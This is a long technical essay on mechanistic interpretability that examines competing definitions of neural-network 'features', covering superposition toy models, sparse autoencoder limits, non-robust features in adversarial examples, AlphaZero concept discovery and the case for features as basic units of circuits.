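The toy experiments show that ordinary training can produce superposition, and that a ReLU network can recover sparse features from it. They can't show what the features of a language model are, because Elhage and colleagues chose the toy features. The loss adds up errors on $x_1$, $x_2$ and so on, so it rewards the network for preserving that particular division of the input. Shi and colleagues point out that anyone can read a toy network's feature directions off its weights. In a trained network with unknown features, researchers first have to hypothesize how properties of the input relate to activations, and then estimate the directions.

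Even in the toy network, the chosen features can't always be recovered. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. When every feature was always present, the networks represented arbitrary directions, and nothing distinguished the 400 features from mixtures of them. So the larger network's neurons can be recovered from the smaller one only if the features are sparse or otherwise distinguishable, much as Olah's independent units were undetermined in the Gaussian case.

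Some evidence connects the toy network to real ones. Shi and colleagues describe a theory in which strong superposition makes a network's loss fall in proportion to $1/m$ as its width $m$ grows, an exponent of 1. The measured exponent for a set of open-weight language models was 0.91, with an uncertainty of 0.04. This fits the idea that real networks use superposition, but the researchers looked at the part of the model that turns the final representation into predictions, and they treated tokens as the features. They therefore assumed what the features were, as in the toy experiments.

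#### How large is large enough?

*Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* (2025) raises the practical objection that we don't know when a network is sufficiently large. There may also be no size beyond which networks stop replacing general neurons with more specific ones. For example, one network might have a neuron for dogs, a larger one might have a neuron for each breed, and a still larger one might have neurons for individual famous dogs. If the general neuron disappears when the specific ones appear, "dog" is not a feature by the footnote's standard, because there is no size beyond which networks keep a neuron for it. The same is true of the breeds if their neurons disappear in the largest network. If each larger network keeps the general neurons and adds specific ones, then "dog", "poodle" and the famous poodle are all features.

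Defenders of the definition can reasonably expect larger networks to keep the general neuron, since later layers often need the information that a dog is present but not which dog it is. Curve detectors, which appear in a range of vision networks, are some evidence for this. But that evidence comes only from networks people have trained, and larger sparse autoencoders do replace some general latents with more specific ones. The toy network above can't settle the question because its list of features ends at $x_n$, so once it has as many dimensions as features, there are no more specific features for it to represent.

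A second toy experiment comes closer, and it doesn't favour the definition. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with one hidden ReLU layer to compute the absolute value of each feature, which could be negative or positive. The network had six neurons for three features, and it used two for each, one computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ and the other $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$, then added their outputs. This is a sensible way to compute an absolute value, but someone who took the neurons to be the features would count six features, when the experimenters had put in three. The task determined how the network used the extra neurons.

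#### Which larger network?

The imagined network could differ from the real one in more than size. When Redwood Research repeated the toy experiments, the boundary between features with their own dimension and features in superposition moved a great deal with the choice of activation function. Elhage and colleagues also expect less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, which run only some blocks of their neurons on each input. A size that is large enough for one architecture may therefore be too small for another. A transformer's residual stream has no neurons in Elhage and colleagues' sense, however wide it is, so the imagined network must have a different design from the real one for that part of a language model.

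The training data matter just as much. A neuron that detects floppy ears helps a network tell dog breeds apart in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, but would be of little use in a network trained on satellite pictures. The natural choice is to train the larger network on the same data and task as the network under study, although the definition doesn't mention this.

With that choice, a feature is a property that is useful to represent for the given data and task, regardless of the network under study. In the first toy experiment, all five properties are features even when the network represents only two. So we need a further condition to say which features a *particular* network has.

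The definition can also miss units that a small network uses. Elhage and colleagues gave some networks pairs of features, $a$ and $b$, that always appeared together, though not at the same strength. When a network had room for only one of the two, it stored the combination $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and discarded the difference. A larger network would store $a$ and $b$ separately, so the definition counts them as the features and the combination as a mixture. But the small network can't represent $a$ and $b$ separately, so its behaviour has to be explained in terms of the combination. Olah's "independent units" handle this case better, because his definition starts from the representation.

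### Features too rare to find

If a feature is anything that some large enough network would devote a neuron to, there could be an enormous number of features. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a language model might benefit from representing every person ever mentioned in writing. In a July 2024 Anthropic update, Olah tried to estimate how many such features researchers were missing. His team had trained a sparse autoencoder on the language model Claude that resolved 13 million latents, which he called features. Some of them responded to individual neighbourhoods of San Francisco. Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections, and Olah estimated that each neighbourhood had at least a hundred such places. He inferred that there were at least a hundred times as many features, and probably more.

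Taken literally, this means over a billion features. Olah called the missing ones a possible "dark matter" of neural networks, by analogy with matter that astronomers can detect only through its effects. He thought they might be the vast majority of features, and that those below some frequency might be impossible to find without a breakthrough.

Olah's inference from what Claude knows to how many features it has is weak. Answering a question about a coffee shop requires information about the shop, but it may not require a separate unit for it. A combination of features for coffee shops, a neighbourhood and a name might be enough, just as four shape neurons and four colour neurons can describe sixteen items. Defining features as the neurons of a larger network makes the inference look more natural, since a big enough network could presumably have a neuron for every coffee shop. The estimate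 also extrapolates from one example to an entire dictionary.

The claim that rare features are hard to find is easier to support. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model a sparse autoencoder as having a fixed number of latents to divide among features of different frequencies. If every feature is either on or off, the best use of $N$ latents is to learn the $N$ most common features. They assume that the $i$-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the value in one of their simulations, the $100N$-th most common feature is $100^{1.5}$, or a thousand, times rarer than the $N$-th. To learn it, a sparse autoencoder would need a hundred times as many latents, and far more text for the feature to appear often enough.

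Michaud and colleagues' main result is that adding latents may not uncover more features. Some features may take values along a curve or a surface, like the points on a circle, and an autoencoder can keep reducing its loss by covering a common feature of this kind with more and more specialised latents. In a simulation with just one such feature, 100 million latents found only 3 million features. By the same reasoning, Olah's 13 million latents might correspond to far fewer than 13 million features. Michaud and colleagues don't know whether this happens in real networks. When their artificial features also varied in intensity, the autoencoders stopped adding latents to them early, so the problem may be minor.

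Researchers have since used "dark matter" for something easier to measure, the part of the activations that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that a linear function of the original activation vector predicts about half of this error vector and more than 90 percent of its norm, or length. The part that no linear function predicts contains fewer features the autoencoder has not yet learned than the rest of the error does. Larger autoencoders also mostly reconstruct activations poorly in the same contexts as smaller ones. Some of the error therefore seems to come from the way the autoencoder works rather than from undiscovered features, and training a bigger one may not remove it.

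An autoencoder can have a small reconstruction error and still miss many features, because a feature that appears once in ten million tokens adds almost nothing to the average error. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) describes a related problem that can also affect common features. In some models, up to 99.9 percent of the variance in the activations lies along a single direction. An autoencoder that reconstructs this direction well can explain 99.96 percent of the total variance while missing 33 percent of the variance in all other directions.

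*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes specialised sparse autoencoders that aim to capture rare concepts in a chosen domain. One trained on suitable text might find features for San Francisco's coffee shops, but the researcher has to pick the domain first, so the method can't count features in domains that nobody has thought to examine. Olah's 2024 figure is still an extrapolation from one model's knowledge, and none of this later work replaces it with a measurement.

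## Human concepts as the standard, and features people do not understand

Some researchers define features in terms of what people can understand, unlike Olah, who defines them as independent units, and Elhage and colleagues, who define them as neurons of a larger network. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as a "human-interpretable input property" that a language model encodes in its activations. For example, a model might extract "animal", "pet" and "has four legs" from the word "dog". On this definition, a quantity that nobody could interpret isn't a feature, however much the model relies on it.

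Barez and colleagues use "feature" in two ways. They define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information, which may have no natural human description. They then use "feature" for any model representation that corresponds to a human-interpretable concept. But their formal definition doesn't require the concept to be human-interpretable. It defines a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activity predicts a concept and has a causal effect on how the model expresses it.

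### Why human concepts are an attractive standard

One argument for using human concepts as the standard is that interpretability researchers want to explain to people how a network works. Rai and colleagues compare the task to turning a compiled program back into source code that a programmer can read. An account in terms of units that nobody understands might be accurate, but it would explain little to its readers. Barez and colleagues agree that the field is largely human-centric, because it seeks an understanding that people can reason about.

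This is a good reason to look for features that people understand, but a weaker reason to define features as things people understand. Biologists also write for human readers, but a protein is part of the cell whether or not they have named it.

A better argument is that naming a concept makes a claim testable. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) adopt a two-part test from earlier work by Freiesleben: a part of a network represents a human concept if it activates on instances of that concept in the input, and if manipulating it changes the role the concept plays in the network's prediction. For example, a part represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds, and if removing it leaves the network unable to solve sums it could solve before.

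A latent's name fixes what counts as an instance before anyone looks at the activations. If a researcher says that a latent represents coffee, she can test it on new sentences about coffee and other things, and may find that it responds to the wrong ones. The coffins in the title count as a mistake only because "coffee" has a meaning that doesn't depend on the latent. If the latent had no name, its "instances" would be whatever activates it, and the claim that it activates on its instances could never be false.

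Automated labelling similarly depends on names, because it cannot score a latent without a description. A language model reads passages on which the latent is active and writes a description, which is then used to predict the latent's activity on other passages. The latent's score is the correlation between its predicted and actual activity.

Naming features doesn't guarantee that researchers can use them reliably. Ronge and colleagues repeated Anthropic's work on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet using public sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1, an openly available model. They could extract latents and steer the model by turning them up or down. But the effects were fragile, depending on the layer, the strength of the intervention and the context, and latents with similar themes were hard to tell apart. A defender of the human-centric definition can fairly reply that names help researchers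 discover these problems.

Still, naming a unit is only one way to commit to a prediction in advance. A researcher could also predict from the weights which inputs will activate an unnamed unit, or predict how the network's outputs will change if that unit is removed. These predictions can also be shown wrong, though the tests are harder to design and explain.

Some evidence also suggests that a fixed list of human concepts leaves out useful information. Concept bottleneck models are networks that must pass their information through a layer of concepts people chose beforehand. According to Barez and colleagues, these models lose accuracy when the list omits something relevant. A newer kind lets the layer carry additional information, which restores the accuracy but also lets through information that people can't interpret. This doesn't prove that the missing information is hard to understand,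 since a longer list might have been enough. But it matters for safety, because the most worrying failures may be ones nobody thought to list. Barez and colleagues suggest that methods that discover features may be more useful there than methods that require people to specify them first.

### The vehicle and its content

Part of the disagreement comes from using "feature" to mean two things. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers sometimes use the word for an internal component, such as a neuron or a direction, and sometimes for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the internal component the *vehicle* of a representation and what it represents the *content*. In a written word, the ink is the vehicle and what the word refers to is the content. For a curve detector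 in InceptionV1, the vehicle is a neuron and the content is a curve at a particular angle.

Vehicles affect other vehicles and together produce the network's output, while their contents explain why this makes sense as a way of doing the task. If a neuron for wheels activates a neuron for cars, we can describe the effect as a weight multiplied by the wheel neuron's activation, but we need the contents to see why the weight should be positive.

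The definitions above now look less like direct rivals. Rai and colleagues define a feature as a property of the input, which is a content. Olah's independent units are vehicles, and the formal definition of Barez and colleagues picks out a vehicle by its relation to a content. Which units make up a representation is a question about vehicles, and the answer depends only on the network. Whether we have a word for what a unit represents also depends on our vocabulary. A unit can carry information and affect the output even if English has no word for that information.

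Researchers can therefore work on either question before answering the other. A sparse autoencoder supplies candidate vehicles that nobody has labelled yet. Someone who wants to know how a model represents the language of a text starts with the content and looks for its vehicle. Williams and colleagues list further questions about content, such as whether language models represent causal facts about the world or only the statistics of words, and about vehicles, such as when a vehicle is a single neuron rather than some other direction.

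Naming a feature doesn't settle what it represents. Williams and colleagues ask what makes a representation stand for cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. According to some theories, the answer depends on the information that internal activity carries, and according to others, it depends on a structural match between that activity and the outside world. Suppose that every cat-shaped thing in the training pictures is a cat. A unit that responds to all of them might mean "cat" or "cat-shaped", and we can't tell which from those pictures alone. So even when a feature seems well understood, its label is a hypothesis, and it may represent something slightly different that nobody has a word for.

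The distinction also allows for units with no content in this sense. Williams and colleagues use "representation" only for components whose function is to encode something outside the system. A network might also have a unit that holds an intermediate result needed for a later step but doesn't stand for anything in the world. Such a unit could be a feature by Olah's definition, but it would be odd to call it an input property.

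### Three ways to lack a word

When someone says that people don't understand a feature, they could mean one of three things. The feature may be *not yet named*, because ordinary words would describe it but nobody has found the right ones. It may be *nameable only with a new word*, because no existing expression fits but people could learn to recognise it from examples. Or it may be *beyond human understanding*, and no amount of teaching would help.

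Each claim needs different evidence. To show that a feature was merely unnamed, a researcher only needs a description in familiar terms that predicts its activity on new inputs. To show that a feature needs a new word, a researcher would have to show that existing descriptions fail, then teach the feature to people and check that they recognise new cases. The claim that a feature is beyond understanding is much harder to support, because people might fail to learn it only because it was taught badly.

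Complexity could be one reason to believe that people cannot understand some features. A feature might assign a different weight to each of 10,000 pixels, with no pattern in the weights. We could write down the whole formula, and a computer could apply it, but nobody could hold it in mind. This is still a matter of degree, since a less patient reader would be unable to hold even a shorter formula in mind.

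We usually can't tell which case an unexplained unit falls into. This includes the GPT-2 neurons that GPT-4 failed to explain and latents that score low in automated labelling. A low score means that the labelling model did not find, from the passages it was given, a description that predicts the latent's activity. A better labeller might find one, so the number of unexplained latents depends as much on the labeller as on the network. Studies are more informative when they use the features that people don't understand, for example by training a second network on them or teaching them to people.

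### Useful features that people cannot see

Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them, are the standard evidence that networks use features people do not understand. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the alterations work by changing features that help the network to classify. These features are too faint for people to notice, but training for accuracy does not discourage a network from using them.

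They define a feature as any function $f$ from an input to a number. This is the broad usage that Olah objected to, but they add conditions. They consider a task with two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and scale each function to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is *$\rho$-useful*, for some positive $\rho$, if

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho,$$

which means that it correlates with the correct label. It is *$\gamma$-robustly useful* if it stays useful when an adversary makes the worst permitted change $\delta$ to each input:

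$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of changes the adversary may make. A useful feature is *non-robust* if it fails this condition for every $\gamma \ge 0$.

Suppose the classes are dogs ($y = 1$) and cats ($y = -1$), in equal numbers. Let $f_1$ be 1 for a long snout and −1 for a short one, and let it agree with the label in 90 percent of pictures of each class. Its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and small changes to the picture don't affect it. Now suppose one corner pixel is 0.01 brighter than average in every dog picture and 0.01 darker in every cat picture. Scaling this brightness to variance 1 gives a feature $f_2$ that always equals the label, so its usefulness is 1. But an adversary who can change the pixel by 0.02 can reverse the sign of $f_2$ in every picture, so its worst-case usefulness is −1.

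A classifier that weights each feature by its usefulness computes $0.8f_1 + f_2$ and outputs "dog" when the result is positive. For a long-snouted dog, the result is 1.8. The attack changes it to 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so the classifier outputs "cat" for a picture that still looks like a dog.

#### Training on robust features only

If this account is right, a network should become harder to fool when non-robust features no longer predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They first trained a robust network on attacked pictures. Then, for each training picture $x$, they changed an unrelated picture until the robust network's last hidden layer responded to it almost as it did to $x$, and gave the changed picture the label of $x$. The features the robust network used in $x$ still predicted the label, but anything left over from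 the unrelated picture did not.

They trained an ordinary network, with no defence against attacks, on these rebuilt pictures. As a control, they rebuilt the pictures using an ordinary network instead of the robust one. The table gives the percentage of test pictures each network classified correctly. The two attacks could change a picture by a total distance of up to 0.25 or 0.5, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

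| Training | No attack | Attack of 0.25 | Attack of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, ordinary training | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Original pictures, training against attacks | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |
| Pictures rebuilt with the robust network | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
| Pictures rebuilt with the ordinary network | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |

Changing only the training pictures raised accuracy under the weaker attack from about 4 percent to 48 percent. The control shows that rebuilding pictures alone doesn't produce this gain. The gain is much smaller than the one from training against attacks, so the rebuilt pictures either lost some robust features or kept some fragile ones. Ilyas and colleagues got the same pattern when the new network had a different architecture from the one used for rebuilding, so the pictures probably didn't just encode the old network's weights.

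#### Training on labels that look wrong

The better-known experiment does the reverse, leaving only non-robust features to learn from. Ilyas and colleagues took each picture in the training set, say of a dog, and picked another class, say "cat". They changed the picture very slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". To a person, the resulting pictures look mislabelled.

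They then trained a new network on this collection and tested it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels. They picked each picture's new class at random in one version and based it on the old class in the other, so that all dogs, for instance, got the same wrong label. They also used nine broad groups of animals from ImageNet.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on the ImageNet groups |
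|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, fixed new labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing among ten equally common classes would give 10 percent. The 43.7 percent is even more surprising than the 63.3 percent, because with fixed labels, a network that learned what people see in the pictures would call real dogs "cats" and get nearly everything wrong. To do well on the test, the new network had to learn the invisible alterations and find the same patterns in ordinary pictures.

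Ilyas and colleagues conclude from these results that, as long as image classifiers rely on non-robust features, we can't expect explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. In their view, a method that only makes explanations look sensible hides part of what the model uses. They propose building human preferences into training instead, so that the model learns features people can recognise.

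Non-robust features also weaken the argument from testability. Nobody had named them, yet the claim that they help classify ordinary pictures led to a risky prediction that proved correct. But the experiment tested these features together. It didn't isolate a single one and show what it responds to, which a researcher would need to do to use that feature in an explanation.

### How far the result goes

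In a reply to Ilyas and colleagues, Gabriel Goh pointed out that the small alterations in their experiment might also change robust features slightly, giving the new network a visible clue to the new label. He found that this leakage could account for a small amount of accuracy in the version with random labels. It is a poor explanation of the version with fixed labels, where the robust features mostly point to the wrong class.

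Goh also found a gap in the definitions, which can count a mixture of a robust feature and a useless one as a useful, non-robust feature. This is the same problem as Olah's "car and cat". For example, the snout feature $f_1$ from the example above can be mixed with $g$, the scaled brightness of a different pixel that varies randomly and has nothing to do with dogs or cats. The mixture $(f_1 + g)/\sqrt{2}$ has a usefulness of about 0.57, all of it due to the snout. If an adversary can shift $g$ by 2, the worst-case usefulness falls to about −0.85, so the mixture counts as non-robust.

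Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definitions allow this, but reply that such mixtures can't explain their results. An attack on the mixture would change only $g$, and a network trained on the altered pictures would learn to rely on $g$. Since $g$ predicts nothing in ordinary pictures, the network would do no better than chance on the test.

Preetum Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples are bugs. He constructed alterations that fool a network but contain nothing from which another network can learn to classify. Ilyas and colleagues say this is compatible with their claim, which is only that *some* adversarial examples exploit useful features. But Nakkiran's result means that fooling a network with an invisible change does not show that the change altered a useful feature.

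A further issue is whether a feature that helps with only one task should count as useful. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that non-robust features are not real, useful features. These features come from networks trained to predict labels, so it isn't surprising that they help to predict labels. A critic can reasonably require a real feature to help with other kinds of learning too, but this standard is stricter than the one in Olah's definition. A classifier may well represent something that helps only with its own task.

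#### Could they be artefacts of the data?

One could also say that non-robust features are artefacts, meaning accidental patterns that have nothing to do with dogs or cats. The experiments count against the idea that they are coincidences in the training pictures, because the networks did well on pictures they had never seen. But the test pictures come from the same collection as the training pictures. If most of the frog pictures in it came from a website that compresses its images in a particular way, traces of the compression would predict "frog" in both sets. The corner pixel in the example would be an artefact of this kind.

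The experiments don't rule this out. It would matter to anyone who wants to learn about animals from the network, but it matters less to the question of what the network represents. In the terms of Williams and colleagues, the vehicle would exist and affect the output, but its content would be "compressed in this way" rather than anything about frogs.

This possibility also shows why the experiments don't support the stronger claim that some features are beyond human understanding. Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as brittle and therefore incomprehensible to people, but a brittle feature can be easy to understand. The corner pixel is non-robust and invisible, yet one sentence describes it completely. Some of the features in their experiments might be just as easy to describe once someone isolates and magnifies them. Others might need a new word, or be too complicated for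 anyone to grasp. The study gives good evidence that networks use features people have not named, but it doesn't show whether people could name them.

### New concepts from a chess program

Chess is a better place to look for features that people have no word for, because players have a rich vocabulary for the game and some programs play better than any person. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human supervision, so its concepts need not match human ones. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find concepts in AlphaZero that strong players lack, and then to teach them to grandmasters.

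They represented each concept as a vector in AlphaZero's internal activity. They found candidate vectors using convex optimisation, a standard way of finding the best solution that meets a set of constraints. For example, they could require the vector to give higher readings along a line of play that AlphaZero preferred than along an alternative it rejected. Nobody had to label the positions with a concept first.

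A search like this can return many useless vectors. The later version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), compares finding new concepts to looking for a needle in a haystack. Schut and colleagues therefore kept only concepts that were teachable and novel. They tested whether a concept was teachable by training another network on positions that illustrated it and checking whether that network then chose better moves. They judged novelty by comparing AlphaZero's games with human ones.

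In the human study, four leading grandmasters first tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new positions of the same kind. Their performance improved, although Schut and colleagues also discuss a concept that was not learned. The study had only four participants and compared their scores before and after they saw the solutions, so practice or easier positions could explain part of the improvement.

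This is the best evidence here for features that people could name only with a new word. The concepts passed a test of novelty, and experts seem to have learned some of them from examples. But a grandmaster might choose better moves by learning to recognise the right kind of position and still struggle to describe the concept, as people often struggle to describe a familiar face. A human-centric definition has to specify whether this kind of recognition is enough.

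We can't tell from the study how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. Schut and colleagues discarded concepts that another network failed to learn, and these might include some that are too complicated for people, as well as some that were never real concepts. A successful lesson also doesn't show that the vector was an independent unit of AlphaZero's representation, because a mixture of two units might also pick out instructive positions.

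Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, looked instead at familiar concepts in a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65 percent accuracy in deeper layers, which they describe as drifting towards "alien representations".

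"Alien" may be too strong. The result shows that familiar concepts become harder to read from the network's activity, but not what replaces them. Deeper layers are closer to the choice of a move, and may drop information about control of the centre once they have used it. They might represent something as ordinary as "this move wins a piece", which a search for control of the centre wouldn't detect. So the finding is at least as consistent with features that people haven't named yet as with features they could never understand.

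### What "human-interpretable" has to mean

Bereska and Gavves expect the gap between human concepts and network features to grow as models surpass people, and they call a definition of features that doesn't depend on people more "future-proof". They also mention that the gap may not grow, because different minds may converge on the same natural categories if those categories are useful summaries of the world. AlphaZero gives some support to both views, since its concepts seem to go beyond what human players knew, but players could learn at least some of them.

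The chess study also shows a problem with requiring features to be human-interpretable. If a feature must be something that someone can interpret now, a concept in AlphaZero became a feature when a grandmaster learned it, although nothing in AlphaZero changed. A network's features would then depend on who has studied it. Defenders of the definition would presumably say that a feature only has to be interpretable in principle, so the concept was a feature all along.

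This reply gives a more sensible definition, but it also removes most of the difference between the two sides. Features that nobody has named yet would count, and so would features that need a new word. The definition would exclude only features beyond human understanding, and none of these studies identifies one. Barez and colleagues cite work suggesting that some network computations may have no faithful description in natural language, but they also say that researchers have barely explored such concepts. Until someone finds a way to recognise such a feature, researchers can't use the definition to tell whether an unexplained unit is beyond human understanding or just hasn't been explained well enough yet.

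## The arguments for features as the basic objects of interpretability

Olah, Elhage and Rai define features differently, but all three assume that interpretability should look for features. *Zoom In* states this assumption most boldly. It claims that features are "the fundamental unit of neural networks", that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Olah and colleagues call these claims speculative and model them on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Biologists still accept two of them, that the cell is the basic unit of living things and that it is both a separate entity and a building block of the organism. The third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues mention this mistake deliberately, because they see value in stating a strong claim even if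 it might be false.

The claims are also partly advice about how to study networks. The advice could be good even if the claim about networks is false, because features might be a useful way to describe a network that isn't made of them.

### The comparison with cells

Microscopes let biologists see cells and ask new kinds of questions. Olah and colleagues hope that looking closely at neurons and weights will change the study of neural networks in a similar way. They also use the comparison to answer the worry that their work is too qualitative, since Robert Hooke discovered cells by drawing what he saw through a microscope, without statistical evidence.

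The comparison with cells helps explain the word "fundamental". A cell isn't the smallest part of an animal, but biologists can explain a lot of what a tissue does by describing its cells and how they interact. Features should play the same role for a layer of a network. But Hooke could see where one cell ended and the next began, while an activation vector has no visible boundaries between features. The same vector can be written as a combination of "car" and "cat" directions, or of the sum and difference of those directions. So the comparison describes what success would look like, but we need some other reason to expect success.

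### Too many inputs, but a finite number of weights

The argument in Olah's note of June 2022 starts from the number of possible inputs. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 pixels with two possible values each, so there are $2^{784}$ such images, or about $10^{236}$. Nobody can check what a network does with each of them, and every extra pixel doubles the number. This exponential growth is known as the curse of dimensionality. People usually raise it as a problem for learning, because a network is trained on only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Olah points out that it is just as much a problem for understanding what the network has learned.

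Almost all of those images are meaningless noise, but even the realistic ones vary in a great many ways. Almost any object could enter a given photograph from any side. If only 300 kinds of object could each be present or absent, there would already be about $10^{90}$ combinations. Olah says he was once quite invested in trying to understand networks only on realistic images, but gave up because of this variety. Researchers can also study toy networks with very few inputs, or a large network's behaviour close to one particular input, but neither approach explains the large network in general.

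A network can be studied through its weights instead of by testing every input. A network that turns the 784 pixels into 100 hidden neurons and then ten outputs has 79,510 weights and biases, and these determine its output for all $10^{236}$ images. An extra pixel adds only 100 weights. Programmers can likewise understand a program without running it on every input, because the code is a finite description of what the program does. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of parameters, but operating systems are also very large, and people often manage to understand them eventually. Olah therefore expects the work to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large program, and he warns against hoping for a short explanation.

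### Dividing memory into variables

A finite description is only useful if we can read it. A weight of 0.7 means little until we know what it connects, just as the instruction `y = x + 5` means little until we know what $x$ and $y$ stand for. *Visualizing Weights* (2021), from the same series of articles as *Zoom In*, compares weights to the compiled instructions of a program and treats them as the fundamental thing to understand. Olah's argument reconciles this with the claim that features are fundamental, because we need features to understand the weights.

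Compiled programs usually lose their variable names, so a reverse engineer has to work out how the program divides up its memory. Suppose four neighbouring bytes hold the values 67, 65, 82 and 83. They could be the letters "CARS" in ASCII or the single number 1,128,354,387. To find out which, she looks at the instructions that use them. If the program prints the bytes one at a time, they are probably letters, and if it adds 1 to all four as a unit, they are a number.

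An activation vector is the network's equivalent of this memory. It has too many possible values for anyone to learn what each one means, so Olah concludes that we must divide it into pieces we can understand separately.

There is an exception. If two layers only multiply by matrices, then

$$W_2(W_1x) = (W_2W_1)x,$$

and we can multiply the matrices together and ignore the vector in between. Transformers without ReLU layers allow something similar, and researchers have analysed small ones by describing every operation in terms of the model's inputs and outputs. Olah compares this to describing a function in a program by its arguments and its result. A ReLU between the two matrices blocks the shortcut. For Bricken and colleagues, a transformer with just one such layer is therefore "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand".

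Bricken and colleagues restated the argument in 2023, applying the curse of dimensionality to the model's internal states instead of its inputs. As models get larger, the space of possible activation vectors grows exponentially, and they see no way to understand or search it unless it decomposes into independent components. This version addresses activations more directly and doesn't depend on how varied realistic inputs are.

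### Why not start with modules?

Olah thinks interpretability is impossible without features, though many people expect the key to be modules, meaning larger parts of a network that each do a separate job. He thinks modules would make interpretability easier. A program written as one giant function is hard to read, but he finds the idea of a program whose memory doesn't divide into meaningful variables "terrifying". He hopes the two approaches will converge, which could happen if similar features gather in the same branch of a network.

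His priority makes sense because modules have to pass information to one another. Suppose a network had a separate module for recognising animals. The module would pass a list of numbers to the rest of the network, and we would have to divide that list into parts to know what information it carries. The exception would be a module that output a single number with an obvious meaning, because we could describe its role without looking inside.

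Olah goes further and calls interpretable features the "ultimate kind of modularity", because they would let us think about each weight independently, as a connection between two features. A small example shows how this works and why the claim is slightly too optimistic.

### Reading a weight as a statement

Suppose a representation has two coordinates, and its features are "wheels", with the direction (0.8, 0.6), and "windows", with the direction (0.6, −0.8). A neuron in the next layer multiplies the coordinates by 1.4 and −0.2, adds a bias of −1.5, and applies a ReLU. The numbers 1.4 and −0.2 don't tell us what the neuron detects. To find the weight from each feature to the neuron, we multiply the feature's direction by these numbers and add the results:

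$$\text{wheels: } 1.4\times0.8 - 0.2\times0.6 = 1, \qquad \text{windows: } 1.4\times0.6 + 0.2\times0.8 = 1.$$

At strength 1, wheels alone or windows alone give 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the neuron stays off. Together they give 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and the neuron fires. We can read the weights as "wheels and windows together", a reasonable rule for detecting cars. But we can't read either weight entirely on its own, since wheels only change the output when there are windows too.

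Olah and colleagues read some of the weights of InceptionV1 in this way. Its curve detectors get most of their input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. A 5-by-5 grid of weights connects each simple detector to each later one. If both detect the same orientation, the positive weights form a curve, so the later neuron fires when short pieces of curve line up along a longer one. Simple detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same curve. The network's dog-head detectors span several layers. One set of neurons responds to heads facing left and another to heads facing right, and each set inhibits the other. Later neurons combine the two sets to respond to a head facing either way.

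These readings are testable, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing one of its weights. They are also incomplete, since even the curve detectors have many smaller weights whose role Olah and colleagues don't understand.

#### Attention heads in the language of features

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of July 2025, Olah applies the same approach to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. Each head has a QK circuit, which determines which tokens it attends to, and an OV circuit, which determines what it copies from them. The earlier *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* described these circuits using eigenvalues because researchers could not yet extract features from superposition. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector that stays on the same line, and a negative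 eigenvalue reverses the vector's direction.

In a vocabulary of two tokens, a head that copies might raise the score for predicting the token it attends to by 2, and the score for the other token by 0.1. The matrix of these effects has the eigenvalues 2.1 and 1.9. If the two amounts are swapped, so that the head favours the other token, the eigenvalues are 2.1 and −1.9. Positive eigenvalues are therefore a sign of copying, but we can't tell from them what the head copies.

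Olah replaces them with features. For any feature $X$, he imagines a feature prev($X$), meaning that $X$ was present at the previous token, and a feature say($X$), which makes the model produce $X$. A copying head turns $X$ into say($X$), and a previous-token head turns $X$ into prev($X$). An induction head, which continues repeated phrases, uses both. Suppose a text mentions Marie Curie and later repeats "Marie". At "Curie", a previous-token head has added prev("Marie") to the representation. At the second "Marie", the induction head attends to the token with prev("Marie"), which is "Curie", and writes say("Curie").

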